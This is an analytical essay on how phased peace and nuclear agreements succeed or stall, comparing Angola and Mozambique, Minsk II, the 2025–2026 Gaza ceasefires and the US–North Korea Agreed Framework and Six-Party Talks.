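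Angola partly fits Walter's argument. UNITA had reason to keep its soldiers, since it might lose the election while the joint army was mostly unformed and the UN had no troops to protect anyone. In 1993 UNITA refused to start demobilising until the UN had 12,000 peacekeepers in place. But UNITA had disarmed less than the government when it returned to war. Savimbi may have kept soldiers out of fear, or to overturn a defeat, as an inside spoiler would. UNITA's slow demobilisation before the vote is consistent with either motive.

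### Mozambique's different terms

Mozambique's government, led by the FRELIMO party, signed a peace agreement with the RENAMO rebels in October 1992, as Angola's was collapsing. FRELIMO had conceded multiparty elections almost two years earlier, but the talks continued, mostly about security. According to Walter, FRELIMO eventually accepted a large UN military presence, a new army with 15,000 soldiers from each side, and RENAMO's continued control of the areas it held. The UN sent about 6,000 people.

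Neither side began to demobilise until the UN troops arrived, and neither had fully disarmed by the election in October 1994. RENAMO lost, and President Joaquim Chissano refused to form a coalition with it. RENAMO kept its authority in the five provinces where it had won a majority, but it did not return to war.

Incomplete disarmament seems to have had opposite effects in Angola and Mozambique. The Secretary-General considered it one of the root causes of Angola's collapse, whereas Walter thinks it helped to reassure RENAMO and advises outsiders to let groups keep some arms openly. This may be because RENAMO's half of the army and control of its home areas made losing the election less dangerous, while UNITA's half of the joint army existed mostly on paper when Angolans voted. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. Mozambique was also suffering from a severe drought, and both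 sides had lost much of their foreign aid, so they had other reasons not to fight.

### Ceasefires that leave terms open

Many ceasefires leave important terms for later talks. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 ceasefires from civil wars between 1989 and 2008. Park counted how many of five flexible features each contained: a right to amend particular terms, a right to amend the whole agreement, planned talks on unfinished details, planned talks on new issues, and no statement that the agreement is binding. Phased agreements often include both kinds of planned talks. Park then measured how long each ceasefire lasted before a signatory's forces took part in violence.

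Each additional feature was associated with a 46 per cent higher risk of a first violation at any given time when counting from the day the ceasefire took effect, and a 32 per cent higher risk when counting from the day of signing. Park's explanation is that groups expecting the terms to change may delay carrying out the current ones, or fight to strengthen their position before the next talks. The period before a ceasefire takes effect can also be dangerous. In 31 per cent of the ceasefires that were eventually violated, parties acted inconsistently with the terms between signing and entry into force.

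Agreements that called for an outside party to enforce the ceasefire had about a 78 per cent lower risk of violation than those that did not. Park concludes that this effect disappears once the analysis includes flexibility, but the study's estimates do not quite support that. The estimated risk is still 70 to 74 per cent lower, though with only 50 ceasefires the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Park also could not tell whether the promised enforcers had arrived before the violations.

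Park warns against concluding that flexible terms cause violations. Parties that can agree on very little may both leave more issues for later and be more likely to fight again. Park's analysis accounts for whether the parties signed after the war had ended, but this captures only part of the difference between easy and hard cases. The measure of failure is also strict, since it treats a single confirmed skirmish the same as a return to full-scale war.

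Comparisons of phased and single-step agreements face a similar problem. If parties use phases mainly when they mistrust each other too much to settle at once, phased agreements could fail more often even if phasing helped. To separate the effects of phasing and mistrust, researchers would need to compare both kinds of agreement in similar conflicts, and few have done so. Civil wars offer few single-step settlements to study, because armies take months to disband.

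## Leaving the hardest question to the second phase

Leaving the central dispute to a second phase lets both leaders sign without conceding on it, but they then have less left to trade when they reach it. If the agreement is vague about who must act first, each side can also say it is waiting for the other.

### Elections or the border first in Ukraine

Representatives of Ukraine, Russia and two Russian-backed separatist areas in eastern Ukraine signed the Minsk II agreement on 12 February 2015. It began with a ceasefire and a withdrawal of heavy weapons. The separatist areas were then to hold local elections under Ukrainian law. Under point 9, Ukraine would begin regaining control of its border with Russia the day after the elections, but would finish only after a full political settlement, including constitutional changes that it had to discuss with the separatists.

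Russia insisted on that order. Ukraine's leaders replied that nobody could hold a free election while Russian and separatist forces controlled the territory and the border with Russia was open. They wanted the foreign troops out and the border secured first. They could also cite point 10, which required all foreign forces to leave but gave no date. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, proposed that the areas' special status take effect provisionally on election day, and permanently if international observers judged the vote free and fair. Ukraine accepted this formula in 2019, but it did not settle who would control the border on election day.

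Clearer drafting would probably not have saved Minsk II, because its text on the border was already fairly clear. Ukraine had signed during a military defeat, and carrying out the steps in the agreed order could have left Russia with lasting influence over part of the country. The elections never took place. In February 2022 President Vladimir Putin said the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and two days later Russia began its full-scale invasion.

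### The ceasefire of January 2025

Israel had been at war in Gaza since 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the territory, attacked Israel and took 251 hostages. A ceasefire took effect on 19 January 2025, with three phases of 42 days each. In the first phase, Hamas would release 33 of the 98 hostages still in Gaza, living and dead, in return for Palestinian prisoners. Israeli troops would pull back from populated areas, and more aid would enter. In the second, Hamas would release the remaining living hostages, the fighting would end permanently and Israel would withdraw completely. The third covered reconstruction and the return of the remaining bodies.

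Phase two therefore contained the question the two sides were fighting over. Israel's government had promised to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force, and Hamas wanted to survive the war. The negotiators left the terms to further talks, which were to start by day 16 (3 February) and finish by the end of the fifth week.

The agreement also provided that, by default, the ceasefire and aid deliveries of phase one would continue after day 42 for as long as talks on phase two continued, and that the mediators would work to keep the talks going. But the text did not specify who would judge whether the talks were still under way, or what would happen if one side never opened them. Israel maintained that it could return to fighting after day 42 if it considered the talks ineffective, and that the United States had confirmed this in a side letter.

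Both sides completed most of the first phase, with some delays. In February Hamas threatened to stop releasing hostages, accusing Israel of holding back aid. Later that month Israel delayed the release of about 600 prisoners for several days to protest the ceremonies Hamas staged at hostage handovers. In the end Hamas returned all 33 hostages, eight of them dead, and Israel released more than 1,700 prisoners.

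Substantive talks on phase two never began. When phase one ended on 1 March, Israel backed a proposal, which it attributed to the US envoy Steve Witkoff, to extend the truce for about seven weeks. Hamas would release half of the remaining hostages on the first day, and the rest if the parties then agreed on a permanent ceasefire. Hamas refused and demanded that phase two go ahead as signed. On 2 March Israel stopped all aid to Gaza. It also kept its troops on Gaza's border with Egypt when they were due to start withdrawing. On 18 March it resumed large-scale air strikes, which killed more than 400 people that day, according to Gaza's health ministry.

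Netanyahu's office said Hamas had repeatedly refused to release hostages and rejected every offer from Witkoff and the mediators, while Hamas said Netanyahu had overturned the agreement. Hamas had the stronger case under the agreement's text, since it was owed talks from 3 February and had no duty to accept a new exchange. Israel relied on the expiry of the 42 days and the side letter. The default term protected the truce only while both sides wanted to keep talking.

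### The October 2025 plan

The next ceasefire took effect in October 2025, under a twenty-point plan that US President Donald Trump had announced in September. This time Hamas was to release every hostage, living and dead, within 72 hours. It freed all 20 living hostages on 13 October, but the return of the dead took until January 2026. Israel released 250 prisoners serving life sentences and about 1,700 people it had detained in Gaza during the war. Its troops pulled back to a "Yellow Line", which left them in control of 53 per cent of Gaza.

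The plan's text did not mention phases, but the officials who oversee it use the term. *Hollow Promises* (2026), a report by the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts and recommends ways to end them, describes what each phase involves. In the second phase, a committee of Palestinian technocrats takes over governing Gaza. Hamas and other armed groups put their weapons "permanently beyond use", an international force and a new Palestinian police force deploy, and Israel withdraws to a buffer zone along the perimeter. The third phase allows the full reconstruction of Gaza and perhaps opens a path to Palestinian statehood.

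Crisis Group found that the text did not specify the exact scope or order of these contentious steps. Israeli withdrawal was to follow milestones "linked to demilitarization", which Israel's army, the international force, the guarantors and the United States, but not Hamas, would agree on later. "Linked" could mean that withdrawal came after disarmament or alongside it, and each side chose the meaning that suited it. This vagueness helped get the plan accepted. Hamas objected to what it called a foreign trusteeship over Gaza, but accepted the plan and left the harder parts for later discussion.

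The plan also had a term for delay by Hamas but none for delay by Israel. If Hamas delayed or rejected the proposal, aid and rebuilding would go ahead in areas that Israel had handed over to the international force.

On 14 January 2026 Witkoff announced the start of phase two. But by late August, according to Crisis Group, neither disarmament nor the second-phase withdrawals had begun, and the technocrats had not entered Gaza. In practice the interim period had continued, because a mediator's announcement could not put into effect steps that the parties had not agreed on.

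Parts of phase one were also incomplete. Israel had agreed to let in about 600 lorries of aid a day "without interference", but deliveries fell far short. On 9 April Nickolay Mladenov, who represents the plan's overseers in Gaza, said that 602 lorries had entered that day, while Palestinian observers and the relevant data indicated about 200. Crisis Group adds that until the end of July Mladenov tended to blame the aid shortfall on Hamas's refusal to accept a disarmament plan, although Israel owed the aid under phase one whether or not Hamas disarmed. Israel could thus bargain again in the second phase with aid it already owed.

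### A roadmap that lasted four days

Mladenov works for the Board of Peace, which Trump chairs and the UN Security Council endorsed to oversee the plan. During 2026 the Board and the parties proposed different ways of linking disarmament and withdrawal. The table draws on Crisis Group's account, which includes its own reading of a copy of the March proposal.

| Version | Weapons | Israeli withdrawal |
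|---|---|---|
| Board proposal, March 2026 | Surrender of all weapons within 250 days, with AK-47 rifles in the first 90 | No explicit link to disarmament |
| Hamas's position in the spring | Heavy weapons go to a Palestinian body, with later talks on light ones | In step with disarmament |
| Roadmap, 30 July | Storage of heavy weapons, registration of personal ones | In phases linked to disarmament |
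| Board statement, 3 August | Surrender of heavy and light weapons and tunnels | After disarmament is complete |

Hamas accepted the fifteen-point 30 July roadmap after the Board adopted some of the group's amendments. The roadmap gave phase two a clear trigger, with disarmament to begin only after the parties had met their earlier ceasefire commitments. Armed groups would then hand their heavy weapons to the technocratic committee on an agreed timetable, and a new verification committee and the international force would monitor the handover. Reuters' *Trump says Board of Peace reached deal for Hamas' complete disarmament* (2026) also described Israeli forces withdrawing as disarmament proceeded. On 31 July Mladenov said that the two processes "must move in lockstep".

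Israel had not agreed to this. Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel* (2026) reports that, shortly before Hamas announced its acceptance, an Israeli political source said the deal did not satisfactorily address Israel's demand for full demilitarisation. On 3 August Netanyahu told Mladenov that Israel would not withdraw or halt its operations until Hamas had given up all its weapons and every tunnel had been destroyed. The Board then announced that Israel would withdraw beyond the Yellow Line only after disarmament was complete, and called earlier reports inaccurate. Six days later Netanyahu told his cabinet that Israel rejected the roadmap.

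*Kushner meets Hamas, heads to Netanyahu to close Gaza deal* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported in mid-August that Trump's team wanted immediate steps on withdrawals, aid, reconstruction and civilian rule, while Netanyahu insisted on full disarmament first. But after meeting Netanyahu, Trump's son-in-law and envoy Jared Kushner gave Hamas 60 to 90 days to begin surrendering its weapons and tunnels, and said the United States would otherwise back Israel to "finish the job". The 90 days ended in mid-November with Hamas still armed. By then Israel had stepped up its killings of Hamas figures but had not returned to full-scale war.

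At the end of November, Israel's caretaker government approved a pilot deployment of the international force, but with a narrower mandate than the Security Council had given it, according to Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026). Israel said the force's only mission was to disarm Hamas. The UN mandate also includes protecting civilians and aid operations, helping to secure Gaza's borders and training police, according to Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026).

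On 3 December the force's commander, the American general Jasper Jeffers, said that it could receive up to 500 troops within 60 days, out of the 20,000 the Board has sought. The first troops will go to an area that the Israeli military controls, according to Cornwell (2026) in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*. Jeffers gave no details of how or when they would begin disarming Hamas, according to Slayton (2026) in *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says*. On 6 December an Israeli air strike killed Nafiz Sobahe, the head of Hamas's military wing, and Netanyahu said his government was committed to an "offensive policy" to destroy the group, according to Naharnet's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026). Fourteen months after the ceasefire began, phase two had still not taken effect.

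### Who failed to do what

Israel's foreign ministry calls Hamas the only obstacle to progress and accuses it of violating the plan. Netanyahu says Hamas must disarm fully and immediately, and that Israel strikes in Gaza only for its own security. His office blamed Hamas and aid organisations for shortages, saying they had failed to collect goods Israel had approved.

Hamas says Israel has not met its own obligations. Its spokesman Hazem Qassem listed these as a real ceasefire, the entry of the technocratic committee, aid, and an end to the blockade, according to Pakistan Tribune's *Israel clears a pilot deployment of the international stabilization force in Gaza* (2026). Qassem said Hamas remained committed to dealing with its weapons under the roadmap. Hamas had dissolved its government in Gaza in early July to show it was ready to hand over power.

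The Board's account has changed. In May Mladenov accused both sides of violations but named Hamas's weapons as the central obstacle (Frankel and Metz, 2026, *Board of Peace envoy Mladenov says ceasefire hinges on Hamas' disarmament*). By November the Board was also blaming Israel. Its adviser Josh Gruenbaum said Israelis who wondered why disarmament had not begun should "ask their own government" (The Jerusalem Post, *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*). He complained that the international force and a local police force had to be in place first, and that Israel had not signed the agreement on the international force's legal status. Israel signed it on 29 November.

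The next day Mladenov told the Security Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments, including the one to end military operations, and that Hamas's promise to disarm was still untested. He said that neither party could treat the other's delay as "a license for its own inaction", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Yet in November the Board contradicted its own account of the order of steps by insisting that the agreement had explicitly put Israel's withdrawal after full disarmament. That does not fit the July text or Mladenov's remark about lockstep.

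Crisis Group mainly blames Israel and the Board. It says Israel made demands that left little room for compromise and used them as pretexts for blocking reconstruction, while the Board mishandled the talks and misrepresented their results. It also doubts that Hamas would comply fully, suggesting that Hamas might try to keep some tunnels and parts of its security apparatus. Crisis Group is not neutral on the order, since it favours disarmament in step with withdrawal. But regardless of which order is better, its quotations from the roadmap and the Board's later statement show that the order was reversed.

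### Whether Hamas had spent its leverage

One explanation for the stall is that the October plan had Hamas give up its most valuable bargaining asset, the living hostages, at the start. They were home within days, and nothing Hamas did afterwards could take that benefit away from Israel. Israel's government no longer had the hostages' families urging it to make a deal to save them. Gaza's residents, meanwhile, could still lose aid, territory and the truce itself. Israel's army has since moved beyond the Yellow Line, and the Board abandoned the July terms after one meeting with Netanyahu. One would expect both if Hamas had few ways left to penalise Israel for delay.

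The January ceasefire is a problem for this explanation. Hamas still held 59 hostages when that first phase ended, about two dozen of them believed to be alive, because the negotiators had deliberately saved part of the exchange for phase two. The war resumed 17 days later. Holding hostages did not secure the second phase, and may have given Israel's government, which argued that military pressure would bring them home, a further reason to fight. The truce that followed the release of all living hostages has lasted much longer. But the two cases differ in other ways, above all in how strongly the United States wanted the war to stop, so this comparison does not show that Hamas gained by giving up the hostages.

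Hamas still has leverage through its weapons, its tunnels and its control of the part of Gaza where most people live. Israel wants all of this to change, but it can wait more easily than it could while hostages were held in Gaza. Armed groups also have reason to fear giving up their last means of defence, so Hamas is least willing to trade the leverage it has left.

Some of the missing leverage may have to come from outside. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026), citing an Israeli official and two other informed sources, reports that Mladenov warned Netanyahu in a November message that the Board might have to give up its mandate over reconstruction if Israel did not start meeting its commitments. Israel approved the pilot deployment the day the article appeared, but it had been under American pressure for weeks, so the warning may not have been decisive.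 The concession was also small, since it allowed in only a few hundred troops and included no withdrawal.

### Whether any order would have worked

The other explanation is that the parties never had a final arrangement that both could accept. If so, their arguments about the order of steps stem from that deeper disagreement. A party that dislikes the final arrangement will object to whichever step brings it closer, so changing the timetable can't resolve the dispute.

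This explanation fits the January 2025 ceasefire well. Phase two required Israel to end the war and withdraw while Hamas was still in Gaza, an outcome Israel's government had never accepted. The two sides would have faced the same disagreement if talks had started earlier or Hamas had kept more hostages for phase two. The explanation also fits Minsk II, where the dispute over elections and the border was partly about whether Ukraine or Russia would have the final say in the separatist areas.

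The October plan is harder to judge because the two sides' positions overlap in places. Both have accepted, at least formally, that a committee of technocrats should replace Hamas's government, and Israel approved its members. The two sides remain far apart on weapons, though the gap has narrowed. Hamas claims a right to armed resistance against Israeli occupation, and at first offered to give up only its heavy weapons and leave the rest for later talks. Netanyahu insisted on including assault rifles, saying that the most damaging heavy weapon "is called an AK-47". Crisis Group found that Israelis agree almost unanimously that Hamas can no longer be a military or governing force. A senior official from one of the mediating countries described a compromise that would let Israel say it had removed Hamas's most dangerous weapons and let Hamas say it had kept its right to resist. Netanyahu flatly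 rejects Palestinian statehood, which the plan leaves to a distant third phase.

Israel's condition for withdrawing is also hard to verify. Clans, criminal gangs and ordinary people in Gaza own rifles too, and Hamas may be assuming that nobody can collect or register them all. If withdrawal depends on a finding that every weapon is gone, Israel can always say that some remain.

The July roadmap came closest to testing the two explanations. If Israel's only worry had been that Hamas would cheat, it could have accepted a small first withdrawal in return for a verified first handover of rockets, and stopped there if Hamas failed to continue. It refused any withdrawal until disarmament was complete, which suggests that Israel's government objected to the end state as well as the steps toward it. But an Israeli leader could reasonably fear that Hamas would surrender some rockets, regain territory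 and keep enough men and rifles to rebuild. Hamas could also have handed over some rockets first to prove its sincerity, but did not. Nobody has carried out even the first exchange, so the evidence does not show whether the obstacle is an unacceptable end state or deep mistrust.

The order of steps did matter to one side. Hamas rejected the Board's March proposal but accepted the July roadmap, and the main changes were the link to Israeli withdrawal and the softer treatment of personal weapons. A better sequence can therefore bring in a party that would tolerate the outcome but fears being cheated on the way, though not one that rejects the outcome itself. Negotiators should find out before phase one whether there is any final arrangement that both sides would tolerate, even if neither can yet say so in public. If there is none, they can still agree on a truce, but they should plan for it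 to have no later phase.

### What the truce achieved while stalled

The October ceasefire sharply reduced the killing. Frankel and Metz report that Gaza's health officials had counted more than 72,724 Palestinian deaths by 13 May 2026, at least 846 of them since the ceasefire. That is about 98 deaths a day before the ceasefire, even including the two-month truce of early 2025, and about four a day after it. By late August the toll since the ceasefire had passed 1,200, still about four a day.

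The truce also brought home the hostages and freed Palestinian prisoners. It partly lifted a siege that had pushed some areas of Gaza into famine in 2025, and food became easier to find. Reconstruction has not begun. About 81 per cent of Gaza's buildings are destroyed or badly damaged, and most people live in tents or crumbling buildings. Crisis Group found nearly all residents crammed into about a third of the territory.

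Israel and Hamas both used the delay to strengthen their control on the ground. Hamas reorganised its ranks, and Mladenov accused it of taxing residents and blocking work on temporary housing. Israel's share of the territory grew from 53 per cent to roughly 60 per cent by Slayton's estimate in December, though Crisis Group had put it at 65 to 70 per cent in August. The longer the stall lasts, the more land Israel has to hand back in phase two and the more control Hamas has to give up.

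## Late deliveries and unchecked compliance in the North Korean nuclear deals

Unlike Israel and Hamas, the United States and North Korea agreed on the order of their later steps in 1994, but they tied most of those steps to a construction project that fell years behind. They also left the most thorough inspections until late in the schedule, so for years neither government could tell whether the other was slow or dishonest.

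### The schedule of the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, after a crisis that had raised fears of war. North Korea belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making nuclear weapons. In 1992 it had reported extracting a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, concluded that it had extracted plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let them resolve the discrepancy, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

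Under the new agreement, North Korea would freeze five plutonium facilities and later dismantle them. The United States would organise a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build two light-water reactors, a type the United States considered less suited to bomb-making. It would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay nearly all of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost.

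The table draws on the GAO report, a summary by the nonproliferation organisation NTI, and the timeline for the later stages in *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001).

| Step | Planned timing | Position in September 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of five plutonium facilities | Within a month of signing | In place since November 1994 |
| Heavy fuel oil | 150,000 tons by October 1995, then 500,000 a year | Continuing, after money shortages |
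| Lower trade barriers, then diplomatic relations | First steps within three months | Some sanctions eased, no embassies |
| Full IAEA inspection | From about 1999, by US estimates | Not begun |
| Key nuclear parts arrive and spent fuel starts to leave North Korea | After the IAEA finds full compliance | Not begun |
| Both new reactors complete | Target of 2003 | First reactor not expected before 2008 |
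| Old reactors dismantled | In stages, once the first new reactor is complete | Not begun |

Full inspection was to begin when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. A later contract defined this as the first reactor's main buildings, without its major systems. US officials told the GAO that North Korea had refused to accept inspection any earlier, because it saw the delay as leverage to make the United States deliver. The officials thought the risk was small because, if North Korea backed out, it would have some oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors, while the United States would have had years of frozen plutonium production.

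### How one delay postponed the next

The oil deliveries were the first part of the deal to run short of money. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, assuming that other countries would pay the rest. They gave much less than he hoped. At a hearing in July 1998, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the subcommittee's chairman said that KEDO was $47 million in debt. It had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons of oil due by 20 October.

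North Korea responded by doing maintenance work at its plutonium separation plant and warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences. It had already told the IAEA that it needed to keep some of the plant's machinery working in case the agreement collapsed, and inspectors let it run this equipment briefly each month. Outsiders could therefore see the new work as routine upkeep, a protest over the oil, or preparation to make plutonium again.

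Reactor construction was even slower. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 and poured the first foundations in August 2002. Full inspection depended on construction, so it was delayed too. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), US officials now expected that by 2005 the project would reach the stage at which North Korea had to be in full compliance. The IAEA needed three or four years to establish compliance, so the Bush administration wanted inspections to begin at once.

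North Korea told the IAEA in 1996 that verification could not start until that stage of construction, and the GAO found this consistent with the agreement's timetable. But if inspectors had started in 2005, they would have finished in 2008 or 2009, and only then could KEDO have delivered the first reactor's key parts. North Korea's insistence on late inspection would have further delayed its own reactors. Kerr (2002) reported in *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor* that in August 2002 North Korea blamed the United States for missing the 2003 target and said the delay might drive it out of the agreement.

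Waiting also destroyed evidence. The IAEA wanted to measure spent fuel rods as technicians sealed them into canisters, because the radioactive traces that revealed the reactor's history were fading. It also wanted instruments on the liquid waste tanks to make sure nobody altered their contents. North Korea called such requests excessive and premature. The IAEA warned that any chance of verifying the 1992 declaration "might be lost".

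### The programme inspectors were not checking

Inspectors watched the frozen plutonium sites and visited some minor ones, but the agreement did not yet require North Korea to let them into undeclared sites. A country can also make bombs from highly enriched uranium, which requires none of the facilities North Korea had frozen. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, US intelligence agencies concluded in the summer of 2002 that North Korea had a covert enrichment programme, probably begun in the late 1990s. A limit on AI chips would have a similar gap if inspectors visited only declared data centres.

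The Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework is dead, long live the Agreed Framework* pointed out that the Agreed Framework did not cover enrichment. But the framework did commit North Korea to take steps to implement a joint declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. KEDO (2002) called North Korea's enrichment programme a "clear and serious violation" of the Agreed Framework, that declaration and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So North Korea could keep the specific promise that inspectors were checking while breaking a broader one outside their checks.

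US officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002 and afterwards said it had admitted to it. On 14 November KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries from December until North Korea took credible steps to dismantle the programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and never resumed it.

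The oil, though, was compensation for the plutonium freeze. Cutting it off over uranium removed a reason for North Korea to maintain the freeze, which inspectors had confirmed. As US officials had predicted, North Korea was left with some oil and unfinished reactors. But it still had its spent fuel, which was not due to leave the country until the key reactor parts arrived, and it soon claimed to have extracted the plutonium.

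### What eight years of freeze achieved

North Korea "complied" with the agreement's fundamental purpose, freezing plutonium production, according to 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015). According to a History News Network article, US intelligence estimated that without the freeze, North Korea could have been producing enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year by 2003. Most of that plutonium would have come from the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished.

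The nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker estimated that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) describes all these figures as highly uncertain. The CIA took a less favourable view of the starting point, judging in January 2003 that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons. The postponed inspections might have shown whether it had.

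The freeze did not stop North Korea from developing missiles or exploring enrichment. Hecker's figures do not show what would have happened if the agreement had survived, since enrichment might have continued in secret. But the plutonium North Korea added after 2002 came from facilities and fuel that the freeze had kept out of use.

### Action for action

In August 2003 China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 North Korea pledged to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in return for aid and political benefits. The parties would proceed in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action", according to the State Department's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005). Matching the two sides' steps was meant to keep either from getting far ahead. At the same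 meeting, the United States announced that it supported ending KEDO by the end of the year, a former KEDO staff member recalled in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021).

The first exchange came only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007), agreed on 13 February 2007, gave North Korea 60 days to shut down its Yongbyon nuclear complex and readmit IAEA inspectors. The other parties would start delivering 50,000 tons of fuel oil, and the United States would begin to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

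To get the deal, the United States had also pledged, outside the text, to resolve a dispute over North Korean accounts at Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, within 30 days. The bank had frozen about $25 million after the US Treasury accused it in 2005 of money laundering. On 19 March the Treasury announced an agreement to release the money, but the transfer stalled, which held up everything else. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the problem seemed to be finding a bank willing to handle the transfer. The Treasury had also kept its rule against Banco Delta Asia in force, which is unlikely to have reassured other banks.

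North Korea refused to shut the reactor or discuss anything else until the money arrived. Kerr reported in *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute* that the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, said North Korea regarded the transfer as a test of American willingness to carry out the February deal. The 14 April deadline passed, the parties resolved the dispute in June, and the IAEA confirmed the shutdown in July. Washington had agreed to release the money and was trying to move it, but North Korea had little reason to believe that the United States was unable to complete a $25 million bank transfer. This delay was at least easy to end, because North Korea could see whether the money had arrived.

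### The missing verification protocol

The second phase lacked such a clear test. *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Xinhua, 2007) required North Korea to disable three facilities at Yongbyon and provide a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes by 31 December 2007. North Korea would receive up to a million tons of fuel oil or the equivalent, including what had already arrived. The document did not require the parties to agree on how to check the declaration.

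North Korea delivered the declaration in June 2008, almost six months late. It reported about 37 kilograms of plutonium, while a US estimate had put production at up to 50 kilograms. Samples from the nuclear sites could have helped explain the difference. The United States now insisted that the declaration was incomplete without a verification protocol and delayed taking North Korea off the terrorism list. North Korea replied that verification belonged to the third phase, and in August it began to reverse the disablement.

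A preliminary agreement in October revived the exchange for a few weeks. The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and North Korea resumed disablement. US officials said North Korea had also agreed to sampling, but only verbally. On 13 November North Korea stated that the written terms limited verification to site visits, documents and interviews, and that even these would begin only after it had received its energy aid.

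The energy aid was also late, Crail reported in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*. The other parties had delivered about 55 per cent of it by late November, while North Korea had removed about 5,000 of its reactor's 8,000 fuel rods, or 63 per cent, by October. North Korea then cut the pace of removal from 30 rods a day to 15, so the remaining 3,000 would have taken 200 days instead of 100. South Korea's foreign minister saw North Korea's refusal to allow sampling as a tactic to create a crisis and win further concessions.

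The talks in December failed because North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling. The United States said fuel shipments would stop, but it had just finished delivering its own 200,000 tons. Russia and China said they would continue theirs, according to Arms Control Today's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. Japan had never begun its share because of a separate dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. The United States had removed North Korea from its terrorism list and delivered its oil before it had a written promise of the inspection it most wanted. In April 2009 North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second nuclear device.

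### Three explanations of the failure

President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the Agreed Framework and North Korea had not. Sigal answers that the United States "first reneged", after receiving at the start the freeze it most wanted. Both claims are too simple. The oil had run late and the reactors were years behind their 2003 target date, but the United States had deliberately avoided committing itself to a construction schedule. North Korea kept the plutonium freeze but broke wider commitments if it was building an enrichment plant.

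If the enrichment work began in the late 1990s, North Korea may have intended to cheat all along, or it may have started hedging as deliveries slipped. Harrison (2005) argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the Bush administration had distorted the evidence. In 2010 North Korea revealed an enrichment plant whose progress surprised many analysts, according to Farley (2010). The plant makes it hard to deny that a programme existed, but it does not show how advanced the programme was in 2002.

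The third explanation is that the deal's design postponed both the inspection the United States wanted and the reward North Korea wanted. Lawrence finds the first two explanations incomplete because neither explains why the deal offered nuclear reactors when fossil-fuel plants would have met North Korea's energy needs much better. The former KEDO staff member suggests that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, valued the reactors most as tangible evidence of a long-term American commitment. If so, every year of delay weakened that evidence.

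The Agreed Framework's design explains its fragility better than it explains its end in 2002. The Bush administration could have tried to negotiate an addendum on enrichment while keeping the freeze. John Bolton, then a senior official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. North Korea could also have offered early inspection to show that it was sincere.

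### When honest delay looks like bad faith

A single late delivery is weak evidence of insincerity, but repeated late deliveries are stronger evidence. Suppose Upland thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Lowland is sincere. A sincere Lowland would deliver late 60 per cent of the time, because its officials are slow, and an insincere one 90 per cent of the time. One late delivery lowers Upland's confidence only to 73 per cent, but five in a row lower it to 35 per cent. This assumes that the delays have separate causes. If a single budget shortage caused all five, Upland should treat them more like one delay, but it may not know the cause.

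An inspection can reveal much more about a government's sincerity than whether it delivers on time. If Lowland would pass an inspection 95 per cent of the time when sincere and 10 per cent when insincere, a single pass would raise Upland's confidence in its sincerity from 80 per cent to 97, and a single failure would lower it to 18. The Agreed Framework postponed its most informative test, so for years each government had to judge the other largely by whether it acted on time.

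The "action for action" principle can make this worse. A party that responds to a late delivery by slowing its own gives its partner the same reason for suspicion. North Korea might have slowed its removal of fuel rods as a measured response to late oil, but a government planning to keep its reactor would have done the same. The principle gave the parties no way to decide whether a delay was excusable or how large a response it justified.

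The Agreed Framework had one safeguard against delay. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to provide a replacement project, subject to Congress's approval, if the reactors were not completed for reasons beyond North Korea's control. But the letter set no date after which a late reactor would count as not completed.

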